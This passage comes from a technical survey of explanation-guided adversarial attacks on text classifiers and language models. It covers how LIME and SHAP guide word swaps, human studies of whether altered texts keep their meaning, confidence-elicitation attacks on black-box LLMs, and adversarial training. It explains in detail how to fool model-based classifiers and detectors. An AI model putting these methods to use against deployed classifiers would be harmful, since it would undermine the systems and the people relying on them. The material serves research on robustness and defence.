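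The experiments covered a CNN, two kinds of LSTM, and the pretrained transformers BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet. To test transfer, the researchers altered texts for one combination of model and explanation method, then measured how much the explanations changed for other combinations. Their measure was the correlation between the word scores before and after, which is 1 if the scores rise and fall together and 0 if they are unrelated. With about 10% of the words changed, some of the transferred texts lowered the correlation by roughly 0.4 more than random synonym swaps did, but they were clearly less effective than texts made for the model being tested.

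So the models react to some of the same changes, which would be unlikely if they had nothing in common. But they may not rely on the same words in the original text, because TextExplanationFooler often made odd replacements, and an odd word may influence any model. Its most frequent swap on IMDB replaced "movie" with "cinematographic". *Estimating the Adversarial Robustness of Attributions in Text with Transformers* (Ivankay, Rigotti and colleagues, 2022), by largely the same team, criticises the earlier attack for such out-of-context substitutions. For example, the attack turned "press the delete key" into "newspaper the delete key".

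Their newer attack, which takes replacements from a masked language model, changed "press" to "hit" instead. The sentence still makes sense and the classifier kept its label with 95% confidence, but the correlation between the old and new explanations was −0.05. Even a natural synonym can make a word ranking useless for the model it came from. This is a problem for attacks such as LimeAttack and Explain2Attack, which rank the words once at the start and don't update the ranking after each swap. The example is a worst case, though, because the attack searches for swaps that disturb the explanation.

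LIME's instability also makes it hard to compare two models' explanations directly. *Are Your Explanations Reliable?* compared LIME's explanations using 1,000 to 7,000 masked copies of a text with its explanations of the same text using the default 5,000. The explanations were on average 84% similar for short descriptions of medical symptoms, but only 71.5% similar for IMDB reviews.

The highest-ranked words were more stable. On IMDB, about 83% of the top five, or roughly four words, stayed in the top five when only LIME's random sampling changed. If LIME's top five words for BERT and RoBERTa had four in common, that overlap would be about the same as between two LIME runs on one model. Lower overlap could come from differences between the models, LIME's noise or both.

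No model was consistently the least stable. On symptom descriptions, 76% of RoBERTa's top three words survived, compared with 88% of DistilBERT's. But on short texts about gender bias, RoBERTa was the most stable of the three, with 93% of its top two words surviving. The researchers say how the model affects LIME's stability remains unexplored.

Any figure for agreement also depends heavily on how it is calculated. Burger, Walter and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust and Accurate Stability Estimation of Local Surrogate Models*, compared two explanations of nearly identical symptom descriptions with several common measures. One gave a similarity of 0.90 and another 0.10. They recommend rank-biased overlap as a reasonable compromise. For two rankings $A$ and $B$ of length $k$, it is

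$$\text{RBO}(A, B) = (1-p) \sum_{d=1}^{k} p^{\,d-1} \, \frac{|A_{:d} \cap B_{:d}|}{d}$$

where $A_{:d}$ is the set of the first $d$ words in $A$. The formula compares the top word of each ranking, then the top two, then the top three, and gives each step less weight than the one before. The parameter $p$, between 0 and 1, controls how quickly the weight falls.

Suppose one model ranks the words of "dull, boring film" as "dull", "boring", "film", and another as "boring", "dull", "film". The Jaccard index, which divides the number of shared words by the number of distinct words across both lists, is 1. The share of positions that hold the same word is 1/3, or 0.33. Rank-biased overlap with $p = 0.5$, rescaled so that identical lists score 1, is 0.43.

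The best measure for an attacker depends on how many words the attack may change. If it may change only one, the low scores are more informative because the two models rank different words first. The order doesn't matter if the attack may change two words, since both models have the same top two.

A more direct test, with no need for a similarity score, would rank the words using one model's explanation, attack a second model in that order, and count how many words had to change. Repeating the attack with the second model's own ranking and with a random order would show how much of the explanation's benefit transfers. Hossam and colleagues came closest, but their selector learned from labelled texts rather than another classifier's predictions, and they didn't try a random order.

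## Do the altered texts still mean what the originals meant?

The altered texts often don't keep the original meaning. When researchers show people the individual word swaps that common synonym attacks make, people judge that fewer than half preserve the meaning. The correct label stays the same much more often than the full meaning does, and that label determines whether the classifier has made a mistake. In the largest human study discussed here, readers gave 86% of TextFooler's altered reviews the original label, compared with 89% of unaltered reviews. For explanation-guided attacks, small human evaluations suggest that the correct label changed in about 7% of LimeAttack's texts and in up to about 17% of XAI-Attack's, depending on the task.

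### When the classifier is right to change its answer

When a swap reverses the meaning, as PWWS's change from "tremendous skill" to "terrible skill" did, the classifier is right to change its answer. Any other competent model will also give the new answer, and that looks like transfer. Let $s$ be the share of altered texts whose correct label has changed, and $h$ the share of those to which the target gives the new label. If $g$ is the rate at which the target misclassifies the remaining texts, the measured transfer rate is

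$$r = (1-s)\,g + s\,h$$

Only $g$ reflects a weakness that the two models share. Suppose the measured transfer rate is 40%, the correct label has changed for a quarter of the texts, and the target gives the new label to 90% of those. Then $g$ is only 23%. A target that made no mistakes would still show a transfer rate of 25%. More accurate targets have a higher $h$, so texts whose correct label has changed inflate their transfer rates more.

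The search for replacements makes this problem worse. An attack may try dozens of words and stop at the first that changes the prediction, and a word that reverses the text's meaning is very likely to change a good classifier's prediction. As classifiers improve, a growing share of the recorded successes will probably come from such reversals, unless the attack filters its replacements well.

### What people say about individual swaps

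The best-known criticism comes from Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*. They attacked BERT on AG News and Yelp with TextFooler, PWWS and two attacks that get their replacements from a masked language model, BERT-Attack and BAE. They showed crowd workers 100 swaps from each attack, with a little of the surrounding text, and asked whether each swap preserved the meaning. The average rating was "somewhat agree" or better for only 24% of TextFooler's swaps, 13% of PWWS's, 7% of BERT-Attack's and 3% of BAE's.

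Most altered texts contain several swaps, so Hauser and colleagues estimated how often all of them would be acceptable. If a share $q$ of swaps is acceptable and $p(i)$ is the share of successful attacks that change $i$ words, then

$$P(\text{valid}) \approx \sum_i p(i)\, q^{\,i}$$

For TextFooler, $q$ is 0.24, so a text with one swap has a 24% chance of being valid, a text with two swaps 6%, and a text with three about 1%. The estimated share of successful attacks that are valid is around 4% for TextFooler and 1% for BAE, so the paper claims that 96% to 99% of successful attacks don't preserve meaning.

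The calculation treats the swaps in a text as independent. If acceptable swaps cluster in certain texts, more texts are valid than it estimates. In the extreme case, where each text's swaps are either all acceptable or all unacceptable, the figure for TextFooler would be roughly 24%. Even then, most of the texts would fail the test. Hauser and colleagues think their estimate is generous, because people are less likely to accept a text with several changes even if each change is acceptable on its own.

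But an altered text can fail this test even when BERT's new label is wrong. If an attack changes "storage" to "warehousing" in a headline about computer companies, the meaning changes, but a classifier that now files the story under sports is still wrong. The 96% to 99% therefore can't be read as the share of successful attacks that caused no real mistake.

Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, looked for the cause in the lists of replacements. They checked 26,600 swaps that PWWS had made in AG News stories against WordNet, using a program to predict each word's sense in its sentence. Only 20% of the replacements were synonyms in the right sense, while 75% were synonyms in some other sense. Counter-fitted vectors, which TextFooler and LimeAttack use, did no better. On average, 0.22 of a word's 30 nearest neighbours were synonyms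 in the right sense, and about 27 had no relation to it recorded in WordNet.

These figures probably overstate the damage. WordNet divides senses finely, and a reasonable substitute that it doesn't list counts as unrelated. In Chiang and Lee's example, "I highly recommend it", they accept only "commend" as a replacement for "recommend". "I highly advocate it" would count as a swap in the wrong sense, although it is still clearly praise.

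### Keeping the label but losing the meaning

In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) asked separately about label, meaning and naturalness. Their 378 participants judged more than 3,000 short reviews, some unaltered and some altered by one of nine attacks until they fooled DistilBERT. Participants' labels matched the dataset's for 88.8% of the unaltered reviews, but only 71.9% of the altered ones.

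The difference between these figures gives a rough estimate of how many labels really changed. If readers label a share $a$ of the unaltered texts correctly and are equally accurate on the altered ones, a share $b$ of the altered texts will get the original label, where

$$b = (1-s)\,a + s\,(1-a), \qquad \text{so} \qquad s = \frac{a-b}{2a-1}$$

This works only for tasks with two classes. The table applies it to the four attacks that Hauser and colleagues tested:

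| Attack | Swaps that keep the meaning (Hauser) | Texts given the original label (Dyrmishi) | Estimated share with changed label | Texts that readers thought altered (Dyrmishi) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 24% | 85.9% | 4% | 61.5% |
| PWWS | 13% | 74.8% | 18% | 65.5% |
| BERT-Attack | 7% | 71.1% | 23% | 63.9% |
| BAE | 3% | 55.4% | 43% | 50.6% |

The two studies rank the attacks in the same order, but they support different conclusions about TextFooler. Jin and colleagues claimed that it preserves meaning, grammar and the label people would give. For these reviews, the claim about labels holds up well. Nearly all of TextFooler's texts keep their label, so DistilBERT was wrong on most of the texts that fooled it. The claim about meaning doesn't hold up, because Dyrmishi and colleagues' participants rated how well the texts kept their meaning at only 2.47 on a scale from 1 to 4.

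Of the four attacks, BAE produced the texts that readers suspected least often, presumably because it uses a masked language model to pick words that fit the sentence, but its texts were also the most likely to have changed label. All these results are for reviews of at most 50 words, and readers might react differently to longer texts or other tasks.

TextFooler's replacement words also help explain why classifiers make real mistakes on its texts. Hauser and colleagues found that the median word it replaced in AG News stories occurred 736 times in the training data, while the median replacement occurred 18 times. About 67% of the original words had their highest relative frequency in stories of the correct class, compared with 25% of the replacements. With four classes, 25% is about chance, so the attack mostly removes evidence for the right answer. The replacements are just as rare for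 any other model trained on the same data, so the texts have a good chance of fooling that model too, even if their correct label hasn't changed.

### Stricter limits on the attacker

Tightening the limits on swaps should show how many attacks work only because loose limits let bad swaps through. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, tried this before Hauser and colleagues' study. They list four constraints that an attack may have to meet: the altered text should keep the meaning, add no grammatical errors, overlap with the original's wording, and not look suspicious. Which constraints matter depends on the use. For example, someone who alters a pirated document to get it past a filter needn't worry about it looking suspicious to readers, who already know it is pirated.

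Morris and colleagues also object to asking judges whether two texts are "similar", because two long passages that differ in one word look similar even if that word reverses the meaning. They instead asked judges how strongly they agreed, from 1 to 5, that the changes preserved the meaning, and proposed a minimum average of 4 ("agree"). TextFooler scored 3.28, and an attack that uses a genetic search scored 2.70.

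They then tightened TextFooler. They raised the minimum cosine similarity between a word and its replacement to 0.9, up from the 0.5 in the software, and the minimum between sentences to 0.98. They also added LanguageTool, a grammar checker. The results against BERT were:

| Dataset | Meaning score, original limits | Meaning score, strict limits | Success, original limits | Success, strict limits |
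|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| MR | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6% | 10.6% |

The limit on word similarity had by far the largest effect. Removing it raised the attack success rate again, to between 53% and 87%, while removing the grammar check added at most about one percentage point.

Strict limits also exclude good synonyms. Hauser and colleagues make this criticism because their workers accepted many swaps that scored below Morris and colleagues' limits. The success rates under strict limits are therefore closer to a minimum for how often a valid attack exists, and they don't show that BERT resists nearly all valid attacks.

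Hauser and colleagues got much of the same reduction just by making TextFooler compare each new version of a text with the original instead of the previous version. With the threshold unchanged, the attack's success rate fell from 85% to 25% on AG News and from 90% to 49% on Yelp. With somewhat higher thresholds, it fell to 8% and 11%, respectively.

Automatic checks can miss changes in meaning and grammar, even with strict thresholds. Chiang and Lee found that the Universal Sentence Encoder gives nearly the same similarity score whether an attack replaces words with synonyms or antonyms. They also took 1,039 grammatical sentences and put an average of 4.37 verbs per sentence into the wrong form. The grammar checker LanguageTool reported an average of 0.97 errors per sentence. High similarity thresholds favour changes of word form, and the grammar checker misses many of these, so an attack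 with strict thresholds often produces ungrammatical text.

Such texts can still reveal real mistakes. In one of Morris and colleagues' examples, the attack changes "Skip the film" to "Skip the films", and BERT's prediction switches from negative to positive. Even if the plural is a flaw, the review is still negative, so the new prediction is wrong.

### LimeAttack's reviews

Zhu and colleagues had two judges assess each of 200 film reviews that LimeAttack had altered to fool BERT. The judges labelled 81.2% of the original reviews correctly and 76.7% of the altered ones. They rated the originals 4.4 out of 5 for fluency and the altered reviews 4.1, and they rated the similarity between the two at 4.5.

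The fall in accuracy from 81.2% to 76.7% suggests, by the formula above, that about 7% of the reviews changed label. If the swaps only confused readers, who then guessed, the confused share would be about 14%. Either way, most of LimeAttack's successes appear to be real mistakes by BERT. But the sample is so small that the true drop in accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from zero to ten points, even if we treat all the judges' answers as independent and assume that they labelled as many originals as altered reviews. The judges are also a rough standard for deciding when BERT is wrong, because they were less accurate than BERT, which classifies about 86% of unaltered MR reviews correctly.

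The similarity score is weaker evidence, because Zhu and colleagues asked the kind of question that Morris and colleagues warn against. LimeAttack usually changes only one word in a review of this length, so the two texts would look similar with almost any replacement. Changing one word can still preserve more of the meaning than changing several. If LimeAttack's swaps were as good as TextFooler's in Hauser and colleagues' study, about 24% of its single-swap texts would keep their full meaning, compared with 4% of TextFooler's texts overall. This estimate is inferred from another attack and may be too high, because LimeAttack's description includes no part-of-speech check.

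### XAI-Attack's inserted words

Since Bayer and colleagues don't require XAI-Attack's insertions to go unnoticed, their human evaluation tests only whether the label survives. Two annotators labelled 100 original and 100 altered texts for each task, with these average accuracies:

| Task | Original texts | Altered texts |
|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 87.9% | 75.3% |
| QQP | 85.5% | 73.4% |
| QNLI | 89.9% | 78.4% |
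| MNLI, familiar genres | 79.8% | 78.3% |
| MNLI, new genres | 76.3% | 83.3% |
| RTE | 91.5% | 96.0% |

Bayer and colleagues call the two sets of results very similar and conclude that the insertions change the meaning in only a few cases. That conclusion is fair for MNLI and RTE, but on the other three tasks accuracy fell by about 12 points, which suggests that between 14% and 17% of the texts changed label.

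One of their examples from QQP shows that whether an added word changes the correct answer can depend on which question it is added to. Two questions ask about abstract classes, one in general and the other "in java". Adding "Java" to the front of the general question makes the two equivalent, so the model is right to change its answer to "duplicate". Adding "Java" to the other question doesn't change its meaning, because it already mentions Java, but the model still switches to "duplicate", which is wrong in this case.

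Excluding the texts whose labels changed lowers the transfer rates from DistilBERT. If BERT and RoBERTa gave the new label to 90% of those texts on SST-2, the rate would fall from 66% to about 61% for BERT and from 38% to about 28% for RoBERTa. On QQP, RoBERTa's rate would fall from 23.5% to about 10%.

### Two pairs of sentences

Chiramal and Soh say that people can't detect their attack's changes, but most readers would find "short stability", which replaced "poor stability", odd. "Short" and "poor" can be synonyms when they mean "insufficient", as in "money is short", but "short stability" sounds more like stability that didn't last. The correct label is still clear, though, because the rest of the text mentions possible bankruptcy and a lack of assurance, so RoBERTa was plainly wrong to classify it as positive.

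"Inadequate stability" is a much better paraphrase. It fooled BERT with 80% confidence but apparently not RoBERTa, so the clumsier wording transferred further. "Hapless stability", which replaces "poor" as if it meant "unfortunate", fooled BERT with the highest confidence of the three, at 90%. One sentence is weak evidence, but it fits the suspicion that attacks work partly because of odd word choices.

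In an invented example, changing "The film starts slowly and never recovers" to "The film begins slowly and never recovers" preserves the label, meaning and fluency. A classifier that changed its answer would be wrong, and if a second classifier made the same mistake, that would be real transfer. But an attack guided by LIME would probably replace "slowly" or "never" instead of "starts", because those words carry the criticism, and a loose synonym for either would change the meaning more. For example, "The film starts gently and never recovers" is a milder complaint.

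An accurate explanation may therefore lead the attacker to the words that are hardest to replace without changing the meaning. Deletion scores would have the same effect, but TextFooler's low rate of changed labels suggests that good synonyms can keep the problem small. Zhu and colleagues compared LIME's ranking with a random word order, and they could have tested for this effect by also having judges label the texts from both versions. If the judges' labels differed from the original ones more often for LIME's texts, part of LIME's 9-point lead on MR would come from altered reviews that BERT classified correctly.

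## Do the attacks work on other tasks and on large language models?

Explanation-guided attacks work on several tasks besides labelling a single text, including predicting a number, comparing two sentences, and answering questions about images and tables. Against language models used as classifiers, LimeAttack succeeded on between 25% and 61% of film reviews, but the test used only 100 reviews and the models are now old. In two more recent tests, small wording changes succeeded less than 8% of the time, though both attacks chose their words without first querying the target about each text. Explanation-guided attacks appear not to have been tested on translation, summarisation or dialogue.

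### Predicting a number

A regression model outputs a number, such as a star rating, so there is no label to flip. An attacker can count any change above a chosen size as a success, or measure how much the average error grows. For $N$ altered texts $x'_i$ with correct values $y_i$, the mean absolute error is

$$\text{MAE} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} |f(x'_i) - y_i|$$

Neither measure gives the attack a clear stopping point. An attack on a classifier can end when the label changes, but an attack on a regression model can keep shifting the predicted number until it reaches its limit on word changes, so the result depends heavily on that limit. The sign of each attribution also matters. To raise a predicted rating, the attacker should replace the words that lower it, even if other words have larger scores.

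Chai and colleagues tested XATA, their LIME- or SHAP-guided attack, on three regression datasets. My Personality contains Facebook users' personality scores, Drug Review contains patients' ratings of medicines, and CommonLit Readability contains ratings of how hard passages are to read. They report that XATA beat gradient-based and deletion-based attacks on both regression and classification, but their abstract again gives no figures.

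Gao and colleagues say they left their LIME attack out of their regression test because LIME needs class probabilities. LIME's linear fit works on any numerical output, so this can only be a limit of the software. They instead used a collection of blog posts to compare BERT-Attack with a new attack based on reinforcement learning. BERT's mean absolute error rose from 6.5 to 10.5 under BERT-Attack and to 14.0 under the new attack, a difference they describe as a lead of about 33%. The new attack added nearly twice as much error (7.5 against 4.0), but it also changed nearly twice as many words, about eight against four in a post of average length. Each changed word therefore added about one unit of error in both attacks.

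An attack can increase a readability model's error even when the model is right to change its score, because replacing a common word with a rare synonym can keep a passage's meaning but make it harder to read. Hauser and colleagues found that TextFooler's replacements are mostly rare words, and an attack on a readability model that used similar synonym lists would have this problem.

### Two texts at once

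Zhu and colleagues also ran LimeAttack on BERT for entailment, another name for natural language inference, with 100 queries per text. Its closest rival was LeapAttack, which uses no explanation:

| Dataset | LimeAttack | LeapAttack | BERT's errors before the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 29.1% | 28.3% | 10.9% |
| MNLI, familiar genres | 49.7% | 49.1% | 14.9% |
| MNLI, new genres | 56.3% | 56.0% | 17.9% |

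LimeAttack works on entailment, but its lead is at most 0.8 points, or eight texts in 1,000. The printed formula implies that the success rates include pairs BERT already got wrong. If they do, the attack itself accounts for about 18, 35 and 38 points of those rates.

Some of those successes may also be correct answers to the altered text. Entailment depends on exact relations between words, so a loose synonym can easily change the correct label. "A man plays an instrument" follows from "A man plays a guitar", but "A man plays a tool" doesn't. Zhu and colleagues' human judges rated only film reviews, so it is unknown how often this happened.

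Some fake-news detectors read an article together with readers' comments, so an attacker can target them without editing the article. *A New Attack Surface* uses SHAP to find the words that push a detector towards "fake" or "real", then has a language model write plausible comments containing those words. The targets include RoBERTa, a CNN and dEFEND, a fake-news detector. This approach preserves the article's meaning, but the attacker has to be able to post comments that the detector will read.

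### LimeAttack on early language models

Zhu and colleagues also attacked five pretrained models as zero-shot classifiers, which means that the models had no training examples for the task. They used 100 short film reviews from MR and allowed 100 queries per review. The last column below is a correction that assumes the success rate includes reviews the model already misclassified:

| Model | Accuracy before attack | Success rate | Share of right answers changed |
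|---|---|---|---|
| T5-L | 93% | 28% | 23% |
| ChatGPT (gpt-3.5-turbo) | 92% | 25% | 18% |
| BART-L | 87% | 42% | 33% |
| GPT-3 (text-davinci-003) | 82% | 61% | 52% |
| DeBERTa-L | 79% | 52% | 39% |

Larger models weren't consistently harder to fool. Zhu and colleagues list GPT-3 and ChatGPT at 175 billion parameters each, but GPT-3 was the easiest of the five to fool and ChatGPT the hardest. T5-L, with 780 million parameters, did about as well as ChatGPT. They conclude that more accurate models resist the attack better. That roughly fits the table, even after the correction, although GPT-3 was more accurate than DeBERTa-L and easier to fool. With only 100 reviews, a measured rate of 25% could plausibly reflect a true rate anywhere from 17% to 35%. The test therefore can't show whether ChatGPT is harder to fool than T5-L, or than the fine-tuned BERT that LimeAttack fooled on 29% of MR reviews.

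LimeAttack again ran separately on each model, so these results don't measure transfer. A much smaller experiment tested transfer by giving ChatGPT 20 reviews from each of five attacks, all altered to fool BERT. ChatGPT changed its answer on four reviews each from LimeAttack, LeapAttack and TextHacker, and on two each from HLBB and TextHoaxer. Four out of 20 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 6% to 44%, and there is no sign that choosing words with LIME made the reviews transfer better than those from LeapAttack or TextHacker. For comparison, a CNN and an LSTM misclassified about 42% of the reviews that LimeAttack had altered to fool BERT, though they also misclassify roughly 20% of unaltered reviews.

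### Newer models and fact-checking pipelines

In the most recent explanation-guided attack on a commercial language model, Gniewkowski and colleagues used SHAP to guide synonym swaps, which changed 7.65% of GPT-4o-mini's correct answers. This figure can't be compared with LimeAttack's 25% on ChatGPT, because LimeAttack analysed each review separately, while the attack on GPT-4o-mini reused one averaged word ranking under a strict similarity limit.

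*Agentic Adversarial Rewriting Exposes Architectural Vulnerabilities in Black-Box NLP Pipelines* tested four fact-checking systems that retrieve evidence for a claim and then judge whether the claim is true. The attacker sees only "true" or "false" and may submit ten versions of each claim. The stated margin of error, 4.3 percentage points, suggests a sample of roughly 500 claims. TextFooler and similar attacks succeeded at most 3.90% of the time against the systems built on modern language models. In another attack, one language model rewrites the whole claim and a second revises the first model's instructions. This attack succeeded 20% to 40% of the time against the same systems and 97% of the time against an older system with a fixed keyword search.

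Part of this gap exists because the attacks had different access to the target. TextFooler needs probabilities, which the pipelines don't return, so the researchers had to run it on surrogate models and transfer the finished texts, while the rewriting attack got feedback from the target itself. The paper acknowledges this difference but still treats the gap as evidence against word-level attacks. A fairer test would also prepare the rewritten claims on a surrogate and submit each one to the target once.

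None of the attacks in that comparison used LIME or SHAP. The ten-query limit would make LimeAttack nearly useless, because it needs one query per word just to rank the words, and a claim of one or two sentences usually has more than ten. Explaining a pipeline is also harder than explaining a classifier. Removing one word can make the system retrieve different documents, so an attacker who sees only the verdict can't tell how much of that word's score comes from its effect on the search and how much from its direct effect on the verdict.

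The named targets in these studies are small or old by 2026 standards. No explanation-guided attack seems to have been tested on a leading 2026 model, or on a language model used as a judge to grade other models' answers.

### What changes when the classifier is a language model

A language model reads an instruction along with the text, and the attacker often can't see that instruction. An attacker who runs the same model with a different instruction therefore has only a surrogate for the target, even though the weights are identical. Zhu and colleagues gave all five models the same instruction, which asked for a one-word answer, "positive" or "negative", so their results don't show how much the wording matters.

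The model may also return no probabilities. This rules out attacks such as Singh and colleagues' genetic search, which cut one pretrained classifier's accuracy from 76.8% to 5.8% but needs the model's raw scores. Formento, Foo and Ng (2025), in *Confidence Elicitation*, get around the problem by asking the model how sure it is:

1. The attacker asks for several guesses at the label, 20 for film reviews and news stories.
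2. A second query asks the model to rate its confidence in those guesses on a five-step scale from "lowest" to "highest".
3. The attacker turns the ratings into points from 1 to 5, adds them up for each class with a small starting value, and divides by the total.

If $\alpha_c$ is the total for class $c$, the estimated probability is

$$\mu_c = \frac{\alpha_c}{\sum_j \alpha_j}$$

Suppose the totals are 60 for positive and 20 for negative, which gives "positive" a probability of 0.75. If a synonym changes the totals to 50 and 30, the probability falls to about 0.63, and the attacker keeps the synonym even though the label is still positive.

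Formento and colleagues tested this on Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, using film reviews, news stories and yes-or-no questions that require some reasoning. They report a higher success rate than SSPAttack, an earlier label-only attack, with fewer queries and altered texts that are closer to the originals. Their attack picks up to five words at random instead of ranking them. An attacker could use the elicited confidence to compute deletion scores or fit LIME, though each masked copy would then take two queries. This has not been tested against choosing words at random.

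Language models often choose their output partly at random, so the same text can get different labels and an attack can appear to succeed by chance. If a model gives the right label 95% of the time whatever synonym the attacker tries, an attack that tests 50 synonyms still has a 92% chance of getting at least one wrong answer, which would count as a success. Formento and colleagues avoid most of this problem by setting the temperature, which controls the randomness, close to zero. Earlier work on elicited confidence used 0.7. If the attacker can't control the temperature, the only check is to submit the altered text several times and compare its error rate with that of the original. The randomness also makes LIME's scores less stable, because each masked copy may get its label partly by chance.

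Masked copies are a doubtful basis for an explanation because they are broken text that the model would rarely receive in use. *LIME-LLM* (2026) uses a language model to fill the gaps, so that every copy is fluent. It reports a 34% to 135% improvement over standard LIME on a measure of how well the scores identify important words. This should also help an attacker, but the experiments did not test attacks, and the method adds the cost of running a second language model to write the copies.

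The amount of text the model must process grows quickly with document length. With LIME's default of 5,000 copies, explaining one decision about a 2,000-word document means sending the model up to ten million words. Scoring larger units reduces this. *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (2025), which applies SHAP to language models that classify financial records, describes earlier work that split a fixed prompt template into segments to reduce computation. An attacker could divide the document into 40 passages of 50 words, delete each passage in turn, and then test each word in the most important one. That takes 90 queries instead of the 2,000 needed to test every word, but it fails if the same point appears in two passages, much as single deletions failed on "dull, boring film".

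The same paper tries a method of explanation that takes much less computation, prompting the model to label a feature's effect as positive, neutral or negative. An attacker could request a word ranking in the same way with a single query, but the model's explanation may not match what drives its decision.

### Question answering

In question answering, an attribution has to refer to one particular answer. Mudrakarta, Taly and colleagues (2018), in *Did the Model Understand the Question?*, attacked a network that answers questions about images by choosing from 3,000 common answers. They explained its top answer with integrated gradients, a method that needs access to the model's gradients. If $F$ is the probability of the chosen answer, $x$ the question and $x'$ an empty question, the score of input $i$ is

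$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

The formula changes the empty question into the real one in small steps and sums each input's effect along the way. Like Shapley values, the scores add up to the total change in probability. The method is not very informative when the network gives the same answer to the empty question as to the real one, so Mudrakarta and colleagues left those cases out.

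The scores showed that the network relied heavily on generic words such as "what", "is" and "many", and often ignored the nouns. For example, it gave the same answer to "how symmetrical are the white bricks" and "how spherical are the white bricks". Mudrakarta and colleagues therefore wrote harmless phrases from words the network found important and put them in front of every question. They also tried phrases made of words that it found unimportant:

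| Phrase added | Its words, to the network | Accuracy (61.1% without a phrase) |
|---|---|---|
| "what is the answer to" | important | 31.7% |
| "in not many words" | important | 32.5% |
| "in not a lot of words" | important | 35.5% |
| "answer this for me" | unimportant | 49.8% |
| "tell me" | unimportant | 51.3% |
| "answer this" | unimportant | 55.7% |

The transfer test of XAI-Attack lacked this kind of control. "In not many words" and "answer this for me" both have four words, but the first lowered accuracy by 29 points and the second by 11. The explanation seems to have made a difference, although six hand-written phrases are a small sample and may differ in other ways. An attacker who tried all three stronger phrases on each question would reduce accuracy to 19%, compared with 46.9% for the three weaker ones. Unlike many synonym swaps, the phrases also leave the question's meaning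 intact.

A similar attack cut the accuracy of a system that answers questions about tables from 33.5% to 3.3%. That system translates each question into a short program, so the attributions referred to the operations and columns it selected, not to the final answer. Mudrakarta and colleagues also studied an existing attack on a third system, which answers questions about a passage. The attack adds a misleading sentence to the passage, and it was 50% more likely to succeed when that sentence contained the nouns from the question that had the highest attributions.

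These are networks from 2018 or earlier, and there is little later work on the same idea. *Exploring Weaknesses of VQA Models through Attribution Driven Insights* (2020) also uses integrated gradients to write questions that a model for answering questions about images gets wrong, while trying to preserve their meaning. *Applying Multilingual Models to Question Answering (QA)* (2022) attacks a BERT-based classifier that decides whether a passage answers a question. Replacing characters that the explanations marked as important lowered the classifier's confidence on many examples. The explanations covered only five examples per class because they required so much computation, so the choice of characters was based on little data.

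### Generated text

When a model writes its own answer, there is no fixed list of labels to explain. One method scores each input word by its effect on the probability of a chosen output, such as the first sentence the model wrote. TokenSHAP, which *Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks* (2025) applies to code, compares whole responses instead. It removes words from the prompt, collects new responses and measures how similar they are to the original. If removing "sort" from a request produces code that no longer sorts, "sort" gets a high score.

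An attacker can use a high score of this kind to find the words that shape the response, but not to find a change that would make the response wrong. If a request for code no longer mentions sorting, for example, the code should change. Translation has the same difficulty, because a synonym can properly change the translation, even though it shouldn't change the label of a film review. A different translation therefore isn't evidence of a mistake, and an attack would need another definition of success, such as a large fall in quality as judged by people who can read both languages.

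There seems to be no published test of an attack that uses attributions to choose which words to change in translation, summarisation, open-ended dialogue or code generation. The work on TokenSHAP uses attributions to explain outputs, not to attack models.

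## How much does adversarial training help?

Adversarial training makes explanation-guided attacks less successful but doesn't stop them. In the only direct test discussed here, Zhu and colleagues ran LimeAttack on BERT classifiers for SNLI, an entailment dataset. The attack succeeded on 29.1% of texts against ordinary BERT, 24.5% against BERT with the A2T defence, and 15.8% against BERT with the ASCC defence. Success rates fell by similar proportions for attacks that don't use explanations. In other work, adversarial training helps most when the attacker's word changes resemble those used in training. Strong protection can also make the classifier less accurate on ordinary text.

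### Training on the worst case

Ordinary training adjusts a model's weights to reduce its average loss, usually the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct label. Adversarial training replaces each text's loss with the highest loss an attacker could cause:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Bigl[ \max_{x' \in S(x)} \ell(\theta, x', y) \Bigr]$$

Here $\theta$ is the weights, $\ell$ is the loss, $y$ is the correct label and $S(x)$ is the set of allowed versions of the text $x$, including $x$ itself. Suppose a model gives a negative review a 0.9 probability of being negative, and replacing words with the most damaging synonyms lowers this to 0.3. The loss is 0.11 on the original review and 1.20 on the altered one. Adversarial training uses the higher loss, so this review would change the weights much more than it would in ordinary training.

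Nobody can compute the exact maximum for a long text. Dong, Ji and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Robustness Against Natural Language Word Substitutions*, put the average number of possible versions of an IMDB film review at $6^{108}$, or about $10^{84}$. Researchers approximate the maximum in three main ways.

The simplest form of adversarial training is to attack the finished model, add the altered texts to the training data with their correct labels, and train again. But retraining changes the model, so the new version may classify those texts easily but now be fooled by other swaps.

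A2T repeats the attack during training instead. Yoo and Qi (2021), in *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models*, first train the model for one pass through the original texts. Before each of three further passes, they attack the current model until the number of altered texts equals 20% of the training set. Training then minimises the sum of the losses on the original and altered texts.

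Adversarial training is practical only if the attack is fast. A2T ranks words by the size of the loss gradient at each word's vector, which is a simple form of attribution. This takes one forward and one backward pass through the model instead of one query per word. A2T took 100 minutes to attack 1,000 IMDB reviews, while TextFooler took 288. Training on IMDB uses 12,000 altered reviews over three passes through the training data, so at these speeds the attacks alone would take at least 20 hours with A2T and 58 with TextFooler.

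The third approach changes the vectors that represent words inside the model, because vectors can move in small steps and words can't. An early version lets the vectors move a fixed distance in any direction. This can miss some synonyms and include many points that don't correspond to any word. ASCC, Dong and colleagues' method, allows only mixtures of a word's synonyms. If $s_{i1}, \dots, s_{iT}$ are the allowed replacements for word $x_i$, including the word itself, and $v$ gives a word's vector, the mixture is

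$$\hat v(x_i) = \sum_{j=1}^{T} w_{ij}\, v(s_{ij}), \qquad w_{ij} \geq 0, \quad \sum_{j=1}^{T} w_{ij} = 1$$

The vector for "film" might become 50% "film", 30% "movie" and 20% "picture". For a text of $n$ words, ASCC minimises

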